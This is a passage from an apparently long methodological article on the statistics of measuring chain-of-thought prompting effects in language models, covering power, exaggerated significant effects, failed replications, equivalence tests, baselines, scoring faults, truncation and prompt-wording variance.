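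They also checked whether power calculations predict significant results. On the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, 19 of 143 submissions improved enough on the validation questions to give an estimated power of at least 80% on the test questions. Fourteen of those 19 (74%) then improved significantly on the test set, compared with three of the other 124.

### Why significant effects are too large

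The standard error in the running example is 3.7 points, so an observed gain must exceed about 11 points to pass the three-sigma threshold. If the true effect is 5 points, any gain that passes is at least twice the true size. The table assumes the same standard error throughout.

| True effect | Chance of reaching three sigma | Average size of the effects that do | Exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
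| 1 point | 0.4% | 12.3 points | 12 times |
| 5 | 4.8% | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 37% | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 84% | 16.1 | 1.1 |

With a true effect of 1 point, about one in seven of the three-sigma results would also have the wrong sign, so chain of thought would appear to lower scores. Card and colleagues, using terms from Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, call the exaggeration a *Type-M error* (for magnitude) and the reversal a *Type-S error* (for sign). In their example with a true difference of 2 points, the significant results overstate it by a factor of 1.9 on average with 500 items and 1.1 with 2,000.

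A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse. If the true effect is 5 points, results that pass 1.96 sigma average 9.6 points, and those that pass three sigma average 12.8. The three-sigma rule reduces false positives, but on a small benchmark it also rejects all measurements of real effects except those most inflated by chance.

The bias comes entirely from reporting only significant results. If an evaluator reports every effect with its interval, significant or not, the estimates are right on average. Repeating the test on new problems also gives an unbiased estimate, which will usually be smaller than the first if the first was barely significant and came from a small benchmark.

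### Sixty system messages and ten questions

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, show how scores change as the sample grows. They combined openers such as "You are an expert mathematician", task descriptions and closers such as "This will be fun!" into 60 system messages, one of them empty. They tried each message with and without chain of thought on three open-weight models, using the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 GSM8K test questions. These are the results for Mistral-7B with chain of thought.

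| Questions | Empty message | Range over all 60 | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% | 20–50% | 6.6 points |
| 25 | 28% | 28–48% | 4.5 |
| 50 | 32% | 32–44% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 35% | 35–44% | 1.8 |

Battle and Gollapudi conclude that trivial changes to a prompt can affect performance dramatically, but their table suggests that most of the changes they tested did not. If some versions of the prompt were much better than others, the spread between their scores would level off as questions were added. Instead, it fell nearly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions, as noise does. If the 6.6-point spread with 10 questions were due to luck alone, the expected spread with 100 would be 2.1 points.

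The empty message's low score is harder to dismiss, because it was the lowest at every sample size. Mistral-7B may therefore do better with some system message than with none. However, the four sample sizes aren't independent tests, because each subset contains the smaller ones. The other two models also didn't show this pattern.

Ten questions were too few to establish even the large effect of chain of thought in the same data. With the empty message, Llama2-70B's score rose from 10% to 60% on the first ten questions, a net gain of five. If no answer changed from right to wrong, the exact p-value is 0.0625. On 100 questions, the score rose from 18% to 63%, a difference of 7.3 sigma by the unpaired formula.

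The title of Battle and Gollapudi's "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts" refers to prompts that the models wrote for themselves with an automatic optimizer. Their main example of an eccentric prompt came from Llama2-70B. It scored 66% on the 50 questions used to optimize it and 52% on 50 others, where an empty message scored 60%. With so few questions, chance could explain both differences.

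### A looser meaning of "detectable"

Some researchers shrink benchmarks to save money. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used the stored results of several hundred models to test how small a benchmark can be and still rank models reliably. They define the *minimum detectable ability difference* as the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which a subset puts them in the right order at least 80% of the time.

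For MMLU-Pro, this difference is 6.6 points with 50 randomly chosen questions and 4.4 points with 100. These figures are much smaller than those in the earlier tables because ranking two models correctly is much easier than showing a significant difference between them. Even two equally good models will usually get different scores, and the definition does not limit false positives.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap of only 0.84 standard errors is enough for the right order 80% of the time. Significance at the 5% level with 80% power takes 2.80 standard errors, and three sigma takes 3.84. This allows a conversion:

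| Random questions from MMLU-Pro | Right order | Significant at 5% | Three sigma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6.6 points | 22 points | 30 points |
| 100 | 4.4 | 15 | 20 |

Choosing questions by a method other than random sampling helps when the subset is very small. Anchor Points, which groups questions by patterns in earlier models' confidence in their answers and picks one from each group, lowers the ranking figure to 4.1 points with 50 questions and 3.7 with 100. With about 250 questions, random sampling does as well as the special methods, and Yauney and colleagues find that ranking models of similar ability often takes that many. They compared models and didn't vary the prompt. Chain of thought might change the confidence patterns that Anchor Points relies on, so random sampling is the safer choice for measuring its effect.

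### A failed replication

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce the benefits of several prompting techniques, including "Let's think step by step". In June 2024 they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 at temperature zero. They picked 150 problems by hand from each of five benchmarks, which covered common sense, science, arithmetic, multi-step questions and trick questions. They compared the techniques with a default prompt, which left the models free to reason.

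Across all models and benchmarks, the chain-of-thought prompt changed accuracy by 0% after rounding (p = 0.8). The largest average gain on any benchmark was 2.8 points, on the arithmetic benchmark NumGLUE (p = 0.18). Among the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the largest gain was 8.7 points (p = 0.14), for Llama 3-70B on CommonsenseQA. The only result reported as significant was a loss of 11.3 points for the same model on StrategyQA. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 30 tests at the 5% level.

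All six models answered the same problems, so how much these results rule out depends on how much the models' errors overlap. The table gives the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 75%, using the unpaired formula.

| Comparison | If the models' errors are independent | If they are identical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model, one benchmark | ±9.8 points | ±9.8 points |
| Six models, one benchmark | ±4.0 | ±9.8 |
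| Six models, five benchmarks | ±1.8 | ±4.4 |

The gains of 30 and 61 points that Kojima and colleagues reported for GSM8K and MultiArith in 2022 would have been easy to detect in any single combination. The replication therefore gives good evidence that gains of that size don't carry over to these newer models, problems and baseline, but much weaker evidence about small gains. On NumGLUE, where earlier work suggests a benefit, the interval runs from −1 to +7 points even if all 900 answers per prompt are independent.

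A paired analysis would have been more sensitive. The reported chi-squared value for the StrategyQA loss, 4.47, matches an unpaired test with a continuity correction for a drop from 120 correct answers to 103. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired test would give roughly 3 sigma, close to the Bonferroni threshold for 30 tests, so Llama 3-70B's loss may be real.

Vaugrante and colleagues say they preferred accuracy to a large sample, which is understandable given that they found, for example, punctuation errors in 10.9% of the CommonsenseQA questions. But they criticize an earlier study for using only 112 problems, and their own sample of 150 reduces the standard error by just 14%. The design could still detect larger effects on a single model. Repeating the question in the prompt significantly raised the scores of both Llama 3 models, with chi-squared values of 13.1 and 19.4.

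In a revised version, *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* (2025), the same three researchers added two older models, Vicuna and BLOOM, and one more prompting technique. They again found almost no significant differences.

### How to show that an effect is negligible

A large p-value doesn't prove that there is no effect, so a claim that an effect is negligible needs its own test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that shrinking a model does not reduce its accuracy, recommends an *equivalence test*. The evaluator declares a margin before the run, for example 5 points, and tests whether any gain or loss is smaller than that.

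The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is +5 points or more and the other of the hypothesis that it is −5 points or less. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level. As *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) notes, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail. A noisy benchmark produces an interval too wide to fit inside the margin, so a small sample no longer helps an evaluator claim "no effect".

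If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs 8.6 × V/margin² problems. With the running example's variance of 0.21, the numbers are:

| Margin | Problems needed |
| --- | --- |
| ±10 points | 180 |
| ±5 | 720 |
| ±3 | 2,000 |
| ±2 | 4,500 |

An effect can be both statistically significant and negligible by this standard. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, used an equivalence margin of 10 points. All 12 models analyzed passed the equivalence test, although McNemar's test found significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages for four of them. A 10-point margin would be too wide for chain of thought, because most of the effects still in dispute are smaller.

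Qwen4-Max scores 2.7 points higher with chain of thought than when asked for a direct answer, with a 90% interval of about 1.7 to 3.7 points. This gain is clearly above zero and would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points would pass neither test, since its 90% interval extends to about 8 points. Its effect could be negligible or substantial.

The choice of margin is partly subjective, so it helps to publish the smallest margin at which equivalence holds. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does this for systems that turn written rules into workflows, using 635 paired items and a declared margin of 5 points. One system based on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. Equivalence to Opus 4.6 held only at 7 points, which the paper calls near-parity rather than a match.

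The same calculation gives a fairer reading of the failed replication. For the average over all six models and five benchmarks, the smallest margin is about 2 points if the models' errors are independent and about 4 if they are identical. For a single model on a single benchmark, it would be about 8 points even if the prompt changed nothing.

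## Differences that are not noise and not reasoning

A significance test can establish that two prompts lead to different scores, but not that written reasoning caused the difference. The comparison prompt may have left the model free to reason too. The marking program may have misread more answers under one prompt, or the model may have responded to the particular wording of the instruction. Adding problems does not rule out any of these explanations. It reduces the noise but not the differences they cause, so those differences look more significant.

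### Which baseline?

Comparing chain-of-thought prompting with a direct-answer prompt measures how much a model gains from reasoning at all. Comparing it with a default prompt measures the gain from an explicit instruction to reason, which is smaller if the model would have reasoned anyway.

Suppose reasoning raises accuracy by g points, and the model reasons on a share q of the problems even with the comparison prompt. If that reasoning is as good as the prompted kind, and the problems where it occurs are typical, then

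measured effect = (1 − q) × g

If a model scores 40% without reasoning and 70% with it, a chain-of-thought prompt gains 30 points over a prompt that prevents reasoning. If the model reasons on 80% of the problems by default, it scores 64% with the default prompt, and the chain-of-thought prompt gains 6 points over that.

Ariel and colleagues' results for Qwen4-Max roughly fit this formula. The gain over a forced direct answer (g) was 16.0 points and the share of long answers (q) was 79%, so the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over the requested direct answer. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

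Different baselines explain much of the apparent conflict between studies. Sprague and colleagues measured a 27.6-point gain on mathematics against a strict direct-answer prompt, while Vaugrante and colleagues found no average change against a default prompt. Both results can be right, though the teams also used different models and problems, which may explain some of the difference.

Whether a model reasons by default also affects how many problems a test needs. With a 30-point gain and 40% discordant problems, about 50 problems give 80% power at three sigma. If reasoning by default reduces the gain to 6 points and the discordant problems to 8%, the same test needs about 310.

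An evaluator can check whether the model reasoned before answering by recording where the answer begins in each reply. For GPT-4o mini on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Sprague and colleagues found that the answer began on average at character 8 with the direct-answer prompt and at character 1,020 with chain of thought. An evaluator can also report the share of replies with reasoning before the answer, since an average can hide exceptions. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 sometimes didn't reason step by step when asked to, or gave its reasons after its score. Reasons given after an answer can't have influenced it, because the model writes in order. A firmer instruction fixed the order, but the model still did worse with chain of thought than without it.

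Models with built-in reasoning may reason at length before starting the visible reply, so the evaluator needs the count of hidden reasoning tokens as well as the reply.

### Gains without written reasoning

A prompt can also raise scores by means other than reasoning. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gave models the whole prompt twice. On a task called NameIndex, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97% with no written reasoning. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not help, so the gain came from the repetition rather than the added length. A chain-of-thought prompt that has the model restate the question first might raise scores partly in this way. Testing this would require a third prompt that has the model restate the question and then answer immediately.

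Older results cast doubt on whether the content of the worked examples matters. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the numbers in their GSM8K examples with Greek letters, PaLM-62B's accuracy fell only from 27.4% to 25.7%, still far above its 10.1% for direct answers. The 1.7-point difference is about one sigma by the unpaired formula. The model needed examples of the right form, but they apparently didn't have to contain real arithmetic.

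*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% with a direct prompt, 69% with chain of thought, and 85% when a suitable direction was added to its internal state during a direct answer. However, each direction works only for its own question, and the method identifies useful states by whether they produce the correct answer, so nobody could get 85% this way without the answer key. The result is evidence that the model can reach the answer without writing a chain, but it does not undermine the 23-point gain from writing one.

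### Answers the program can't read

A scoring program has to find the answer in a reply before it can mark the answer. If the program fails to find answers more often with one prompt than with another, the two prompts will get different scores even if the model solves the same problems with both.

Suppose chain of thought makes no difference to a model's accuracy on a benchmark of 1,000 problems. The model gets 800 right with each prompt. It solves 740 with both, 60 only with chain of thought and 60 only with the direct-answer prompt. Now suppose the scoring program can't read 5% of the direct answers, perhaps because the model wrote the text of an option instead of its letter. If these failures are random, the direct-answer prompt loses credit, on average, for 37 of the 740 problems solved with both prompts and 3 of the 60 solved only with the direct-answer prompt.

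| | Answers all readable | 5% of direct answers unreadable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, chain of thought | 800 | 800 |
| Right, direct answer | 800 | 760 |
| Only chain of thought right | 60 | 97 |
| Only direct answer right | 60 | 57 |
| McNemar's z | 0 | 3.2 |
| Exact p-value | 1 | 0.002 |

The effect is 4 points and passes a three-sigma threshold. With 4,000 problems, the same fault would produce 6.4 sigma.

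On the 150 problems of the running example, 5% is about 8 answers. If the direct answer was correct but unreadable on 8 of the 24 problems gained, the true counts are 16 gained and 9 lost. The effect falls from 10 points to 4.7, and the exact p-value rises from 0.0135 to 0.23.

Something similar probably happened in a few of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons, although they adapted the program to each model and benchmark and published its failure rates. The last column below excludes the unreadable replies, on the assumption that they were counted as wrong in the original scores.

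| Model and benchmark | Effect as scored | Unreadable, direct answer | Unreadable, chain of thought | Effect among readable replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, ARC-Challenge | +10.7 points | 10.0% | 0.0% | +1.5 points |
| Qwen 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | +8.6 | 10.7% | 0.7% | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o, LSAT reading comprehension | +6.7 | 9.7% | 0.0% | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GSM8K | +48.6 | 0.0% | 10.5% | +58.6 |

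Nearly all of the gain disappears in the first two rows, and in the third it becomes a loss. In the last row, the fault lowered the chain-of-thought score. When the prompt included worked examples, which show the model the expected format, only 0.1% of Llama's chain-of-thought replies were unreadable and it scored 96.1% instead of 85.6%.

Leaving out unreadable replies could bias the result, because they may be more common on hard problems. It is safer to calculate the effect twice, counting them all as wrong and then all as right. For GPT-4o mini, this gives an effect between +0.7 and +10.7 points. The gains on mathematics are large enough to remain either way, so the study's main conclusion still holds.

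The marking rule can change a score even when every reply contains an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5-7B scored 32% in one condition under exact matching and 99% when the marking program ignored the sign of the number. The paper gives its key results under both rules. Its main finding, that accuracy collapses when the text supplied to the model ends with a wrong answer, holds under both.

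Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid marking causes much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the team scored it by the probabilities it gave to the answer options. The standard deviation was 28 points. When another language model read the replies and judged them, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

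Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge. On MATH, a program that recognized equivalent expressions also worked, giving results about as stable as the judge's.

### Replies that run out of room

A length limit mainly affects chain-of-thought replies, because they are longer. A reply that hits the limit before reaching an answer usually counts as wrong.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), one of five wordings for MMLU questions omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off. Messing excluded that wording, and differences among the other four accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including the fifth, with its cut-off replies marked wrong, would have raised that share to 70%.

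*StemBind* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, found lower scores with reasoning than without it in ten paired comparisons. To rule out truncation, the paper reports that at most 5.4% of replies hit the length limit in any row. This check is useful, but truncation at that rate could still explain a fall of up to 5.4 points. The paper's error analysis is better evidence. With reasoning, the models made 8.6 more errors per 100 items in tracking which object a rule applied to, and truncation wouldn't cause that.

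The overall rate of unreadable or cut-off replies can hide a problem with a single prompt. In a 2023 study of ten prompts, 80 of about 11,900 replies (0.7%) hit the limit. Many came from one prompt that asked for a dialogue. If all 80 had come from that prompt, its rate would have been 6.7%. Evaluators should therefore report unreadable and cut-off replies separately for each prompt, and read a sample of both by hand.

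### One phrase among many

"Let's think step by step" is one of many ways to ask for reasoning. Researchers who use this prompt to make a claim about chain of thought in general are treating it as a sample of those ways, just as they treat the benchmark problems as a sample of possible problems.

Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues reported the ten-prompt study in *An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets* (2023), which appeared in a journal as *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (2024). They tested six models of the time at temperature zero on 198 questions, 33 from each of six multiple-choice datasets. They scored the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Their "Direct" prompt contains no instruction, so it is a default prompt.

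| Prompt | GPT-4 (95% interval) | Average of six models (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work it out step by step "to be sure", after the question | .83 (.77–.90) | .53 (.50–.57) |
| "Let's think step by step" | .80 (.73–.87) | .51 (.47–.55) |
| Work it out step by step "to be sure", before the question | .79 (.72–.86) | .50 (.46–.54) |
| Spell out every detail | .79 (.71–.86) | .52 (.48–.56) |
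| Rephrase the question first | .78 (.71–.85) | .54 (.51–.58) |
| Plan first | .77 (.71–.84) | .50 (.46–.54) |
| Add facts and sub-questions | .77 (.70–.84) | .51 (.47–.55) |
| Answer, then critique the answer | .76 (.69–.84) | .49 (.45–.53) |
| Dialogue between professor and student | .74 (.66–.81) | .47 (.43–.51) |
| No instruction | .71 (.64–.79) | .49 (.45–.52) |

The intervals reported by Hebenstreit and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that gains from chain of thought were robust across models and datasets. For GPT-4, the best prompt beat the default by .12, or about 2.4 sigma by the unpaired formula. The Bonferroni threshold for nine comparisons with one baseline is 2.8 sigma, which a paired test might have reached. Over all six models, the nine reasoning prompts averaged .51 and the default .49, a difference of about one sigma.

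There is also little sign that one reasoning prompt was better than another for GPT-4. The nine scores span .09. If all nine prompts were equally good, the expected span would be about .11 if their errors were independent and .08 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

The clearest wording effect in the data is in an older model, davinci-002. It scored .53 when the longer step-by-step instruction came after the question, .33 when the same instruction came before it, and .41 with no instruction. The gap between the two positions is about 3.6 sigma. An evaluator who tried only one position would have concluded that chain of thought helps this model or that it hurts, depending on the position.

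### Wording as a source of variance

Let σ_w be the standard deviation of the true effect from one wording to another. If an evaluator tries W wordings on the same n problems and averages the effects,

variance of the average effect ≈ σ_w²/W + V/n

where V is, as before, the variance of the paired difference on one problem. Only the number of wordings reduces the first term. The table uses the running example's V of 0.21 and supposes that σ_w is 2 points. The fourth column shows how often an ordinary 95% interval, which ignores wording, would contain the average effect over all wordings.

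| Problems | SE that ignores wording | Actual SE, one wording | Coverage of the 95% interval | Actual SE, five wordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 3.7 points | 4.2 points | 92% | 3.8 points |
| 600 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 82% | 2.1 |
| 2,400 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 59% | 1.3 |
| 15,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 28% | 1.0 |

Wording hardly matters with 150 problems, but with 15,000 the interval is so narrow that it usually misses the true value. Messing found the same pattern when language models instead of people judged pairs of chatbot replies. With a single judge and a single wording, coverage was reasonable for 100 comparisons but fell to 78% for 2,000.

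Someone who only wants to know about one exact phrase can ignore σ_w, since the wording is then fixed.

The size of σ_w for chain-of-thought instructions remains uncertain, and two 2026 measurements of wording seem at first to disagree. Messing's four MMLU wordings scored between 83.9% and 85.3%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That is a small part of the error on Messing's 200 questions, but it would be the larger part on all 14,042 MMLU questions, where question-sampling noise is only about 0.3 points.

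In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that changes to the prompt account for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models' scores and more than a quarter in commercial ones. They altered the questions themselves, with typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases that kept the meaning. They ran each version only once, so the figures include answer-sampling noise, and they treat them as upper limits.

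Romanou and colleagues' share is for the variance in single answers, while Messing's is for the average score. A paraphrase that turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong ones right adds a lot to the variance in single answers but leaves the average score unchanged. Hua and colleagues' human-marked answers show how both figures can be right, since 27% of the questions changed between right and wrong across the 12 templates while the average scores barely moved. σ_w should include only the part of a wording's influence that pushes many problems in the same direction.

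Even that part changes a chain-of-thought effect only if it differs between the prompts with and without chain of thought. Romanou and colleagues found that typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 2.79 points without chain of thought and by 2.38 points with it. The effect of chain of thought was therefore only 0.4 points larger on the damaged questions.

Messing recommends running a small pilot that tests several wordings on the same problems, and treating direct versus chain-of-thought prompting as a separate factor instead of as two more wordings. An evaluator could write five versions each of the direct and chain-of-thought prompts, keep the answer format identical, and compare the average scores of the two sets. The spread within each set, after subtracting sampling noise, estimates σ_w.

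### Equal computation

Chain of thought also uses more computation. In *StemBind*, the reasoning runs had 10 to 25 times as many tokens available as the direct ones. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining answers from several prompts.

The usual way to give a baseline more compute is to sample several answers and take a majority vote. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 answers is correct 85% of the time. But if the model is correct only 40% of the time, voting lowers this to 15%. Voting therefore helps only if the model is already more likely to be right than wrong on most problems.

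When the answer is a single token, sampling one direct-answer prompt many times and taking the most common answer gives the token with the highest probability. Greedy decoding picks that token in one run, so a baseline that already uses it gains nothing from the vote. Voting across several wordings of the prompt makes a better baseline, because different wordings can produce different answers to the same question.

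If one chain-of-thought reply takes as much computation as 20 direct answers, the matched baseline is a vote among direct answers to 20 wordings of the question. The evaluator treats the result of each vote as one answer and applies the sign test as usual. The computation total should include reading the question 20 times, which can take more computation than generating the answers when questions are long. This comparison is necessary to claim that reasoning is a better use of computation, but not for a developer who wants the higher score however much computation it takes.
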